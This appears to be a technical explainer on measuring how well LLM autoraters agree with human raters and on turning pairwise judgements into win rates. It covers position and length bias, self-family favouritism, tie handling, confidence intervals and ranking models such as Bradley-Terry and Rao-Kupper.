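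Baig and colleagues found that some of the failure occurred because models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers its question, although the instructions told them not to. This drove 42% of the models' explanations for pairs of proposals that shared a question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is worse than guessing would usually do. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

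A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The estimate fits the paper's schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals. The test therefore compares quick judgements, and more time might change the results for both. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning effort, from 48% at the low setting to 60% at the maximum.

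A model that judges proposals poorly may still do research well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate, fixed model wrote the code, and measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In that test a model sees the result of each experiment and can correct its course, whereas a judge of proposals has only its own opinion. Conversely, a model's skill at a task is weak evidence that it will grade the task as people do.

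### How agreement varies with the task

The table compares the autorater's agreement with people to the human ceiling on several kinds of task. The first row comes from EUDAIMONIA, the test for undesirable behaviour towards users.

| Task | Autorater and person | Two people | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling undesirable behaviour | 86.7% | 88.9% | not a comparison of two outputs |
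| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 85% | 81% | dropped |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 66% | 63% | counted as a third verdict |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 65.7% | 70.8% | half credit |
| Research proposals (TASTE) | 60% | 77% (estimate) | dropped |

Each row fairly compares an autorater with people, but the rows aren't comparable with one another because they differ in how ties are handled and in the level of chance agreement. The two MT-Bench rows are 19 points apart even though they describe the same judge and the same answers.

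Autoraters come closest to human raters when looking for a particular behaviour in a text, and fall furthest behind when predicting whether an idea will work. Results from other fields fit this pattern only loosely. Nagl and colleagues' judge matched the average human grade on law exams, but not the human grades for individual answers. In He and colleagues' study of software text, the judges fell short of a held-out human rater even on fairly concrete questions, such as whether a commit message explains what changed.

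Low agreement between people also makes the autorater's result harder to interpret. If two people agree on 53% of pairs, as the researchers did before their discussion, an autorater that also reaches 53% has matched them without showing any skill. The team should compare human agreement with chance before using that agreement as a standard.

### Presentation order

The chatbot team also needs to know which kinds of answer the autorater wrongly favors, because a consistent bias toward the first answer, or the longer one, can change the win rate.

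To test for an order effect, the team can run every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. Suppose that in 400 verdicts from 200 pairs, the answer shown first wins 220 times, the answer shown second wins 140 times, and 40 are ties. Each answer appears first exactly once, so an unbiased autorater would give the first position a half-win rate, which counts each tie as half a win, of 50%. In this example the rate is (220 + 20) / 400 = 60%, a bias of 10 percentage points.

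Zheng and colleagues tried this on pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5.

| Judge | Same verdict after the swap | Favours the first answer | Favours the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining verdicts were in the wrong format. The test is hard because the answers in each pair are similar, and even people might not be able to tell some of them apart. But a team that compares two versions of the same chatbot will have many pairs like this.

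The order of the options still affects much newer models. In TASTE, swapping the two proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a model might give a proposal a 60% chance of being better when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 47.5%, so the model narrowly prefers the other proposal, although it would have picked this one if it had seen only the first order.

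Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models whose ratings changed most after the swap still tended to agree less with the researchers. Averaging removes the bias towards one position, but it doesn't make the model a better judge. Swapping the order is therefore a useful first check on a candidate autorater, especially as it needs no human ratings.

Treating contradictory verdicts as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did, means the tie rate partly measures the autorater's inconsistency. With GPT-4, the order effect alone would make at least 35% of their similar pairs ties. Showing each pair once in a random order requires half as many judgements and removes the order bias on average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

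Zheng and colleagues also added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, which raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. They point out that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, and that the examples might introduce new biases.

### Length and polish

To test whether an autorater prefers long answers, the team takes an answer, changes one feature that shouldn't matter, and has the autorater compare the two versions. This is a better test than swapping the order of the answers, which won't reveal the preference because the long answer is still long after the swap. Comparing the lengths of winners and losers doesn't settle the question either, since longer answers may be more complete.

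Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then put the reworded items before the originals, so a five-item list became ten items with every point repeated. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or two of the 23. All three had correctly judged two identical answers to be a tie, so passing that simpler check doesn't rule out a length bias.

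These judges are old, and crude repetition would probably fool few current models. The chatbot team should test subtler changes, such as adding a polite opening paragraph, extra headings or a closing summary. It should also plant factual errors, for example by changing the refund deadline in a well-written answer and comparing that answer with a plain but correct one. If the autorater prefers the answer with the wrong deadline, the team has found a serious fault without a panel of raters.

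Polish is harder to handle than padding because people care about it too. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including how its files looked. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate with human experts rose by 5 points. Better formatting may account for only some of that rise, since the prompt also asked for correct content.

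An autorater that rewards good formatting may be agreeing with people. The team should also show some of the altered pairs to people and compare the size of the effect. If people prefer the tidier response 60% of the time and the autorater prefers it 85% of the time, the autorater's preference is 25 percentage points higher. When the alteration is empty padding or a wrong price, the team can decide the right answer in advance.

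### Favouring the autorater's own family

An autorater may favour answers from its own model or from other models by the same company. The team can check this by comparing the autorater's leniency towards different model families. Leniency is the autorater's win rate for a system minus the human win rate for that system on the same outputs. The win rates below are invented, and each is against the same baseline.

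| System | People | Autorater | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the autorater | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Different family | 45% | 49% | +4 points |

The autorater scores both systems higher than human raters do, but the increase is 8 points larger for the system from its own family. This is enough to reverse the human raters' ranking, which puts the other family's system ahead.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the models really favoured their own answers.

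The evidence from GDPval that graders favour their own models is also incomplete. Its GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. But the grader could have agreed less because it was too harsh on those models rather than too lenient. The 14-point gap in the Inspect Evals run suggests leniency, but that run covers only GPT-5. Establishing favouritism would also require evidence that the grader is less lenient to models from other companies.

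Hiding the systems' names doesn't fully solve the problem. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style would remove these clues, but it could also change the quality of the answers.

An autorater may also favour its own model family for reasons other than a shared developer. For example, it may score long answers higher, and its own family may happen to write them. Repeating the comparison with an autorater from a third company helps to separate the two explanations. If that autorater shows the same 8-point difference, the cause is more likely to be something about the answers than a shared developer.

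The chatbot team needs this check most if the cheaper model comes from the same company as the autorater and the old model doesn't, because any favouritism would then raise the new system's win rate. If both models come from the autorater's company, much of the favouritism should cancel out. In TASTE, one model wrote every proposal, so favouritism towards a company's own models can't explain why models chose the wrong proposal.

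### Severity

The mean signed difference shows whether an autorater is stricter or more lenient than people, provided that everyone rated the same answers. Otherwise, a person's low average could mean either that they rate strictly or that they happened to get worse answers.

Rasch analysis, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the two. The version for several raters assumes that

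log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = q − s − t(k)

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives score k, q is the quality of the answer, s is the severity of the rater, and t(k) is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. Software estimates all of these together. It can compare raters who saw different sets of answers if the sets overlap enough to link them.

Severity is measured on a log-odds scale, so the same difference in severity changes the pass rate more for some answers than for others. Suppose the only scores are pass and fail, and the autorater is one unit more lenient than a certain person. If the person would pass an answer 50% of the time, the autorater would pass it 73% of the time, a gain of 23 points. If the person would pass it 88% of the time, the autorater would pass it 95% of the time, a gain of only 7 points. A team that measured leniency only on very good answers would therefore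 underestimate its effect on borderline ones.

The model assumes that a rater is equally severe towards every answer, which isn't true of an autorater that favours its own model family. The team can test this by adding a term for each combination of rater and system. They should check the uncertainty around these terms before drawing conclusions from them, because there are 200 answers from each system and only a handful of raters.

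The formula is for absolute ratings. For side-by-side ratings, where general strictness mostly cancels, the mean signed difference is enough.

### When to expect good agreement

A large difference in quality is the most consistent predictor of agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly all the lopsided MT-Bench comparisons, and GDPval's grader agreed with people most when judging the weakest models. The TASTE researchers also agreed more with one another about pairs of proposals that one of them had scored at least two points apart.

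It also helps to give the autorater a reference solution to check the answers against. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with two answers shown in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, it failed in 6, and it often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. It failed in 3 when the researchers first had it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then gave it that solution as a reference for grading.

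GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, so the answers had misled it. Current models are far better at maths, and 20 trials are very few, but a reference should still help where an autorater can't know or work out the facts, such as how many days a particular company allows for refunds.

The chatbot team could give the autorater the current price list and refund policy, even if the chatbots don't have them. With this privileged information, part of the task becomes looking up facts rather than forming an opinion. The human raters should get the same documents, because otherwise the autorater might disagree with them only where it is right. The team can then measure agreement on the same pairs with and without the documents to see how much they help.

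More context isn't always better, though. In TASTE, models did worse on proposals that shared a question when they could see that question. A reference can also be out of date. If the company extends its refund deadline and only the new chatbot has the updated policy, an autorater with the old policy will mark the chatbot's correct answers about the deadline as errors.

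## Turning seven-point scores into a win rate

The chatbot team has 200 signed scores and wants one figure comparing the new system with the old one. Suppose only a score of 0 counts as a tie, so even "slightly better" is a win. (Under Meta's rule for Llama 3, those slight preferences would be ties.) The new system then has 70 + 20 + 10 = 100 wins, 30 ties and 24 + 26 + 20 = 70 losses.

### The half-win rate

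The half-win rate gives each system half a win for every tie:

half-win rate = (wins + ties / 2) / n

For the new system this is (100 + 15) / 200 = 57.5%. This is its chance of winning if we pick one of the 200 pairs at random and settle any tie with a fair coin toss. It wins outright 50% of the time and ties 15% of the time, and winning half of those ties adds 7.5 percentage points.

The number of ties is n − wins − losses. Substituting this into the formula gives

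half-win rate = 0.5 + (wins − losses) / (2n)

or 0.5 + 30 / 400 = 57.5%. The half-win rate therefore depends only on how many more comparisons a system wins than it loses. If one win and one loss both become ties, the rate stays the same. Parity is always 50%, however many ties there are, and the two systems' rates always add up to 100%.

Treating each tie as a fair coin flip assumes that raters would split evenly if they had to pick a winner. If they instead chose the old system in 25 of the 30 tied pairs, the new system would have 105 wins out of 200, or 52.5%. Depending on the split, the win rate could be anywhere from 50% to 65%. Asking raters to pick a winner in the tied pairs would show whether an even split is realistic.

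### Other ways to summarise the same pairs

| Summary | New system | Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rate | 57.5% | 42.5% | How often would this system win if a coin settled the ties? |
| Wins only | 50.0% | 35.0% | How often is its answer better? |
| Wins-plus-ties share | 65.0% | 50.0% | How often is its answer at least as good? |
| Wins after dropping ties | 58.8% | 41.2% | When one answer is better, how often is it this system's? |
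| Wins minus losses | +15 points | −15 points | How many more comparisons does it win than lose, per 100? |
| Mean score | −0.02 | +0.02 | How strong is the average preference, if all steps are equal? |

All of these are correct, but readers tend to compare any win rate with 50%, which is the wrong comparison for two of them. If two equally good systems tie on 30% of pairs, each has a wins-only share of 35% and a wins-plus-ties share of 65%. In the table, the baseline's wins-plus-ties share is exactly 50%, which looks like parity, but the baseline loses 30 more comparisons than it wins.

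Dropping ties still gives evenly matched systems a 50% win rate, but it can exaggerate a small difference. A system with 3 wins, 1 loss and 196 ties wins 75% of the decided comparisons. Its half-win rate, which counts each tie as half a win, is 50.5%, and this describes two systems that almost always tie much better.

The mean score is the only figure in the table that reflects the size of each preference. A team could include some of that information in the win rate by giving partial credit, rising in equal steps from 0 for a score of −3 to 1 for +3, which would put the new system's rate at 49.7%. Counting each "much better" verdict three times, whichever system it favours, would give 50.4%. Either change removes nearly all of the new system's lead, but both, like the mean, depend on arbitrary values for the labels. Reporting the half-win rate beside the number of pairs at each score is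 simpler.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that any evaluation grounded in preferences has to be some form of win rate. The argument is based on how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, and leaves out how strongly they prefer it. This is a good reason to choose a win rate when the team knows only which answer people prefer, but a weaker reason to ignore strength of preference when the team has seven-point scores.

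### The margin of error

To calculate the uncertainty, score each win as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0. The half-win rate is the average of these scores. Their variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average, and since 0.5 squared is a quarter, this comes to:

variance = share of wins + share of ties / 4 − (half-win rate)²

On the 200 pairs, the variance is 0.50 + 0.0375 − 0.3306 = 0.2069. The standard error is the square root of 0.2069 / 200, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 51.2% to 63.8%, so the new system's lead is probably not just luck in which questions the team sampled.

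The same calculation for the mean score gives an interval from −0.26 to +0.22, which includes zero. The team has fairly good evidence that the new system wins more often than it loses, but no evidence that the average preference favours it.

Dropping the ties doesn't strengthen the evidence. The estimate rises from 57.5% to 58.8%, but the interval widens to 51.4% to 66.2% because only 170 pairs are left. Both estimates are about 2.3 standard errors above 50%.

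Ties make the interval for the half-win rate narrower. For two evenly matched systems, the variance per pair is (1 − share of ties) / 4. With 200 pairs, the margin is 6.9 points with no ties and 3.1 points if 80% of the pairs are ties. The narrower interval is reasonable when the answers really are about equally good, but an autorater that can't tell them apart produces the same narrow interval around 50%.

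Coarse scoring can also make a real lead look smaller. Suppose one system would win 70% of comparisons and lose 30%, but the autorater gives equal scores to a random 60% of the pairs. The system then gets 28% wins, 60% ties and 12% losses, so its win rate, counting each tie as half a win, drops from 70% to 58%. A tie rate of 60% is realistic for absolute ratings. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gave tied scores to about two-thirds of pairs, and when it scored four answers to a prompt, at least two almost always shared the top score.

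The formula works well for 200 pairs but is less reliable for small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and found that common methods can give miscalibrated intervals, including the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests directly on an autorater's scores, because an ordinary interval doesn't account for the autorater's errors. The interval from 51.2% to 63.8% has the same limitation, and correcting it requires a sample of human ratings.

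### Matching answers by prompt

A team with absolute ratings has two ways to calculate a half-win rate. It can compare the two systems' scores on each prompt, or compare every score from one system with every score from the other. Suppose the autorater gives these scores from 1 to 7:

| Question | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed refund | 2 | 3 |
| Delivery date | 4 | 5 |
| Opening hours | 6 | 7 |

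The new system wins on every question, so its win rate by prompt is 100%. Comparing each of its scores with each of the old system's scores gives nine comparisons, and the new system wins six of them, or 67%. It loses the other three because its answer to a harder question is compared with the old system's answer to an easier one. For example, its 3 on the disputed refund loses to the old system's 6 on opening hours.

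The two methods can even put different systems ahead. If the new system's answer on opening hours scored 1 instead of 7, the new system would still win two of the three questions (67%) but only three of the nine comparisons (33%).

The second method is the basis of the Mann–Whitney U statistic, a standard tool for comparing two groups of scores. U is the number of these comparisons that one group wins, counting each tie as half a win. Dividing U by the total number of comparisons gives the chance that a random score from that group beats a random score from the other, with ties broken by a coin flip.

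This is the right choice when the two groups have no natural pairs. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) uses it to check whether a model's scores place accepted papers above rejected ones, since no accepted paper is paired with a particular rejected paper. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same half-tie rule to random draws from two distributions.

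The chatbot team can pair its scores by question, because both systems answered the same 200 questions. Arawjo recommends comparing within items because this cancels noise that the paired scores share, such as the difficulty of the question. Comparing every score from one system with every score from the other would also produce 40,000 comparisons from only 400 ratings. Treating those comparisons as independent would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is far too small.

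Side-by-side ratings avoid the choice altogether, because the autorater only ever compares two answers to the same question.

### Repeated ratings of one prompt

The team faces a similar problem if it rates each pair more than once. Suppose the autorater judges all 200 pairs five times and gives the same verdicts each time. The half-win rate is still 57.5%, but putting n = 1,000 into the formula shrinks the interval to between 54.7% and 60.3%. The team has learned nothing more about how the systems handle other questions, so the narrower interval is wrong.

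Real repeats usually differ a little, which makes them worth something. If the team rates each pair m times and the correlation between two ratings of the same pair is r, then:

effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five ratings per pair and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 238 independent ones. The margin of error falls only from 6.3 points to 5.8 for five times the cost, so the team would usually do better to spend the money on new questions.

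The simplest solution is to average the ratings of each pair and then calculate the interval from the 200 averages. *mimeo* (2026), which tests a tool that turns experts' public writing into skills for AI agents, does this for verdicts in both presentation orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other average 0.75. A win and a loss average 0.5, the same as two ties. Because the averages can be 0.25 or 0.75, the shortcut for the variance no longer works, and the team has to calculate the variance directly from the averages.

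The same rule applies when three people rate each pair, when several questions come from one customer's conversation, or when a reviewer ranks several designs. A ranking of four designs implies six pairwise results, but they all come from one review. *FigmaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on interface design, warns against treating every pair in such a ranking as a new human vote.

### How developers report ties

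Cohere used the half-win formula for the human evaluation of its *Command A* model. Annotators chose among five verdicts, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and Cohere then counted strong and slight preferences the same. Using all five points for the win rate didn't change the ranking of the models, but Cohere kept the five options because they helped annotators feel confident in their ratings.

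That result won't hold for every pair of systems. In the chatbot team's data, using all seven points lowers the new system's win rate from 57.5% to 49.7%, because its losses tend to be larger than its wins. Cohere's models may have had a similar mix of strong and slight preferences.

Against GPT-4o, Command A had a half-win rate of 50.4% on 350 general prompts, 51.4% on 150 reasoning prompts and 46.8% on 300 coding prompts. Ignoring ties, which narrow the margins of error, those margins would be about 5, 8 and 6 points, so none of these results clearly separates the two models. An earlier version of Command A had scored only 30.0% on the coding prompts. The 16.8-point rise could have come from about 17 losses in every 100 comparisons becoming wins, or from about 34 becoming ties, and the half-win rate doesn't show which.

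Older results show how much the choice of summary can matter. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that its largest chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and so lost 32.5%. That is a win rate of 36%, a half-win rate of 51.8% if ties count as half a win, or a wins-plus-ties share of 67.5%. ChatGPT's own wins-plus-ties share was 64%. The two models were nearly level, although 36% alone suggests that Llama 2 lost and 67.5% alone suggests that it won comfortably.

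Touvron and colleagues reported the win and tie rates separately for this comparison, so readers can calculate all the other figures. For another comparison, with GPT-4 as the judge, they excluded ties and reported wins / (wins + losses). Readers who compare the two sets of results without noticing this change could easily misread them.

GDPval's public leaderboard also has two headline figures, a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, which shows the win rate by default on its own page. A later poster by Patwardhan and colleagues reports a wins-plus-ties rate of roughly 74% for the top model against human experts, and mentions a "50% parity line".

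A 50% line is too generous if it counts ties as wins. A model with 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses would reach it, even though its win rate is only 45% when each tie counts as half a win. The top model's lead is safer because it lost about 26% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless ties made up at least 48% of the total.

Papers from 2026 still differ in how they count ties:

- *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people compare games made by AI agents, gives both sides half a win for a tie and also when the voter considers both games bad. It keeps the two kinds of vote separate in its records and leaves out skipped comparisons.
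- *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), on AI agents that do research, counts a tie as a win for neither side. This makes little difference to its results, because only 4 of 168 comparisons on one test and 6 of 189 on another were ties. A task it excluded, on which five entries had perfect scores, would have added ten more.
- *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports the win rate minus the loss rate, which it calls the win difference. This contains the same information as the half-win rate, but parity is 0.

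The chatbot team should publish its wins, ties and losses as well as the half-win rate, for example "57.5% (100 wins, 30 ties, 70 losses)", so that readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer. If raters can mark both answers as bad, the team should report those pairs separately.

### Rating models for many systems

A half-win rate is enough for two systems. When there are dozens, and some have faced stronger opponents than others, researchers usually fit a model that gives each system a strength. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site of that name used the Bradley–Terry model to rank more than 50 systems from about 240,000 votes. If d is the strength of system A minus the strength of system B, then:

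chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. One solution is to count each tie as half a win for each system before fitting the model. On the chatbot team's data, this gives a strength difference of 0.30, which the formula converts back into a 57.5% chance of winning. This equals the half-win rate, so the model adds no information when there are only two systems.

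The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, treats ties as an outcome in their own right. It adds a threshold, η, below which a judge can't tell the two systems apart:

chance of a win = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − η)))

chance of a loss = 1 / (1 + e^(d + η))

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Both d and η have to be about 0.31 to reproduce 50% wins, 15% ties and 35% losses. The fitting procedure estimates η from the number of ties, so the team doesn't choose it the way it would choose a tie threshold for its own scores.

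The Davidson model, from 1970, also makes ties more likely between systems of similar strength, but uses a different formula. With only two systems, the ratio of their strengths is the ratio of wins to losses, here 100 to 70, which is equivalent to the 58.8% that the team gets by dropping ties. With many systems, ties do affect the strengths, because a tie with a strong opponent is evidence that a system is strong.

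Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, compared 30 versions of these models on 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes for 129 systems. They counted 20.4% of the votes as ties. Slides for the same project by Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) give the share as over a third, possibly because they define a tie differently. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad".

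Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold for all systems predicted ties poorly. They let the threshold vary between pairs of systems, using a limited number of shared factors to avoid estimating thousands of separate thresholds. The table shows the typical error in the Rao–Kupper model's predicted number of ties for a pair of systems, so lower is better. The right-hand column comes from fitting the model to 90% of the data and testing it on the other 10%, so only figures within the same column are comparable.

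| Thresholds | Error on the data used for fitting | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Varying, 10 factors | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Varying, 20 factors | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Using ten factors halved the error on new data, but using twenty hardly reduced it, apparently because the larger model had started to fit noise. Ameli and colleagues say their method cuts the errors about a hundredfold, but the table shows about a sixfold reduction at best. The larger figure may refer to a different measure of error.

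The treatment of ties had little effect on the ranking. The top systems' positions were stable across the models, while lower positions varied more. Ameli and colleagues found that allowing for correlations between the systems' performances changed the rankings more than the treatment of ties did. Counting ties as half wins is therefore probably good enough for a team that wants to know which system is best, but predicting how often two systems will tie requires a model that includes ties.

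### Answers generated from shared randomness

The tie rate also depends on how the team generates the answers. A language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so it can give two different answers to the same question. Even comparing a model with itself will therefore produce some wins and losses.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tried giving both models the same random numbers. Two identical models then write identical answers, and similar models write more similar answers than they otherwise would. The method changes only which answers end up in the same pair, not how often each model gives any particular answer.

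Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the new system gives a good answer 60% of the time and the old system 50%.

| | Separate randomness | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|
| New system wins | 30% | 10% |
| Ties | 50% | 90% |
| New system loses | 20% | 0% |
| Wins-plus-ties share | 80% | 100% |
| Wins after dropping ties | 60% | 100% |
| Half-win rate | 55% | 55% |

With shared randomness, the new system gives a good answer whenever the old one does, so it never loses. Every summary changes except the half-win rate, which depends only on wins minus losses. That margin is 10 points in both columns because it equals the difference between the two systems' chances of giving a good answer.

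Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on six Llama models, three of which were compressed versions of another. GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to 500 questions, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. For one compressed model, shared randomness increased the number of ties by 24% against the original, and by 11% and 15% against the other two compressed versions. The extra ties lowered average win rates because the researchers counted only outright wins. The original and this compressed version shared first place with separate randomness, at 38.6% and 38.3%, but the original ranked first alone with shared randomness, at 36.7% to 35.6%.

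They also give an invented example in which the choice reverses a ranking. Three models answer two questions, with these chances of a good answer:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% |

If only wins count, Model 3 comes first with separate randomness and Model 1 comes first with shared randomness. Counting each tie as half a win would avoid this reversal. Model 1 would then have 50.4%, Model 3 50.0% and Model 2 49.6%, whether the randomness is separate or shared.

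The half-win rate can still depend on how answers are paired. If answers can be good, mediocre or bad, a different pairing can change the balance of wins and losses, as it did when the three chatbot questions were compared in two ways.

Shared randomness can also save money. On tests with right and wrong answers, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions, with the largest savings for very similar models. The method requires control over how both models pick tokens, and it is simplest when they use the same set of tokens. The chatbot team could use it if the cheaper system is a compressed version of the old model, but probably not if it comes from another company. The team should disclose any use of shared randomness when reporting the tie rate, because the same two systems would tie less often with separate randomness.

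## Setting the threshold for a tie

The chatbot team's half-win rate of 57.5% counts "slightly better" as a full win. If slight preferences count as ties instead, the same 200 scores give a rate of 45%, which puts the baseline ahead. The two rates differ only in the tie threshold, k, which is the largest score in either direction that counts as a tie.

### Where ties come from

Some ties come from the threshold, and others come from the autorater rating the two answers "about the same". The latter are usually the most informative, because the autorater was given both answers and could have picked one.

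An autorater that scores answers separately can give two of them the same score. GPT-5's coarse scores produced many such ties, and Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, found them in a task with known correct answers. A model turned pictures of tables into HTML, and a judge scored its successive attempts from 0 to 100. The judge gave equal scores to 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs of different attempts at the same table, depending on the data set. Among pairs in which one attempt was at least 0.05 more accurate on a measure from 0 to 1, 23.6% to 42.2% still tied.

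The rule for breaking those ties determined whether the judge looked useful. Kim used the judge's scores to choose the best of eight attempts at each of 476 financial tables. When several attempts shared the top score, taking the earliest beat choosing at random, but taking the latest did worse. The attempts tended to get worse with each revision, so part of the improvement under the "earliest" rule came from the rule itself rather than the judge.

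If the team shows each pair in both orders and averages the scores, contradictory verdicts can also become ties. A +1 and a -1 average to 0, but so do a +3 and a -3, where the autorater picked a different clear winner each time.

Finally, the analyst can use the threshold k to treat small differences as ties. The team should record the source of every tie, because a declared tie is evidence about the two answers, whereas a contradiction after swapping their order is mostly evidence about the autorater.

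### The same scores at three thresholds

These are the results for the 200 invented pairs:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that count as ties | 0 | -1 to +1 | -2 to +2 |
| Wins | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Ties | 30 | 120 | 166 |
| Losses | 70 | 50 | 24 |
| Half-win rate | 57.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| 95% interval | 51.2% to 63.8% | 40.7% to 49.3% | 43.7% to 49.3% |
| Wins-plus-ties share | 65% | 75% | 88% |

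At k = 0 the new system is significantly better than the baseline, and at k = 1 it is significantly worse. Both results are correct, because the new system gives the better answer more often, but the baseline's answer is usually better when the difference is large enough for most users to notice. Readers who see only one of the two half-win rates will get the wrong impression of the system.

The wins-plus-ties share rises with k regardless of which system is better, because a wider threshold can turn losses into ties but never creates a loss. The baseline's share rises from 50% at k = 0 to 85% at k = 1 and 95% at k = 2. At k = 3 every pair is a tie, so both systems reach 100%. A developer could choose k = 2 and report that the new system is "at least as good in 88% of cases" without mentioning that the baseline scores 95% on the same measure.

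### When a wider threshold reverses the order

The half-win rate depends only on wins minus losses, so it helps to split that lead by the size of the preference.

| Size of preference | New system ahead | Baseline ahead | New system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 70 | 20 | +50 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 26 | -6 |
| 3 steps | 10 | 24 | -14 |

The lead at threshold k is the sum of the rows for score sizes greater than k. It is 50 - 6 - 14 = +30 at k = 0, -6 - 14 = -20 at k = 1, and -14 at k = 2.

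If one system leads at every preference size, a wider threshold moves its half-win rate towards 50% but doesn't change which system is ahead. Suppose the new system had led by 6 among two-step preferences and by 14 among three-step preferences, instead of trailing by those amounts. Its half-win rate would be 67.5% at k = 0, 55% at k = 1 and 53.5% at k = 2.

The order can reverse only when slight and stronger preferences favour different systems. In the team's data, the new system leads by 50 on slight preferences and trails by 20 on stronger ones, so it leads overall, but removing the slight preferences puts the baseline ahead.

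A wider threshold isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose that over 200 pairs, a system has 50 more losses than wins among slight preferences and 60 more wins than losses among stronger ones. Its half-win rate is 52.5% at k = 0 and 65% at k = 1, because the wider threshold counts the slight preferences, where the system trailed, as ties.

### Rules in use

Developers disagree about whether a slight preference should count as a win or a tie. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta counted only "better" and "much better" as wins, which corresponds to k = 1. In *Command A*, Cohere counted both slight and strong preferences as wins, which corresponds to k = 0.

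Chiang and colleagues kept the slight preferences but gave them less weight. In an automated test, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 350 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. A significant win counted as three wins, any other win as one, and a tie as half a win. This rule needs no threshold, but the factor of three is as arbitrary as a choice of k.

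To reduce length bias, WildBench, a 2024 test built from real users' requests, turned a slight win into a tie if the winning answer was much longer than the losing one. Suppose that, in the 200 pairs, the winner was much longer in 35 of the new system's 70 slight wins and 5 of the baseline's 20. Under this rule, the new system would have 65 wins, 70 ties and 65 losses.

| Rule | A slight preference counts as | New system's half-win rate |
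|---|---|---|
| *Command A* | a win | 57.5% |
| Chiang and colleagues | one win, against three for "much better" | 50.4% |
| WildBench | a tie if the winner is much longer | 50.0% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | a tie | 45.0% |

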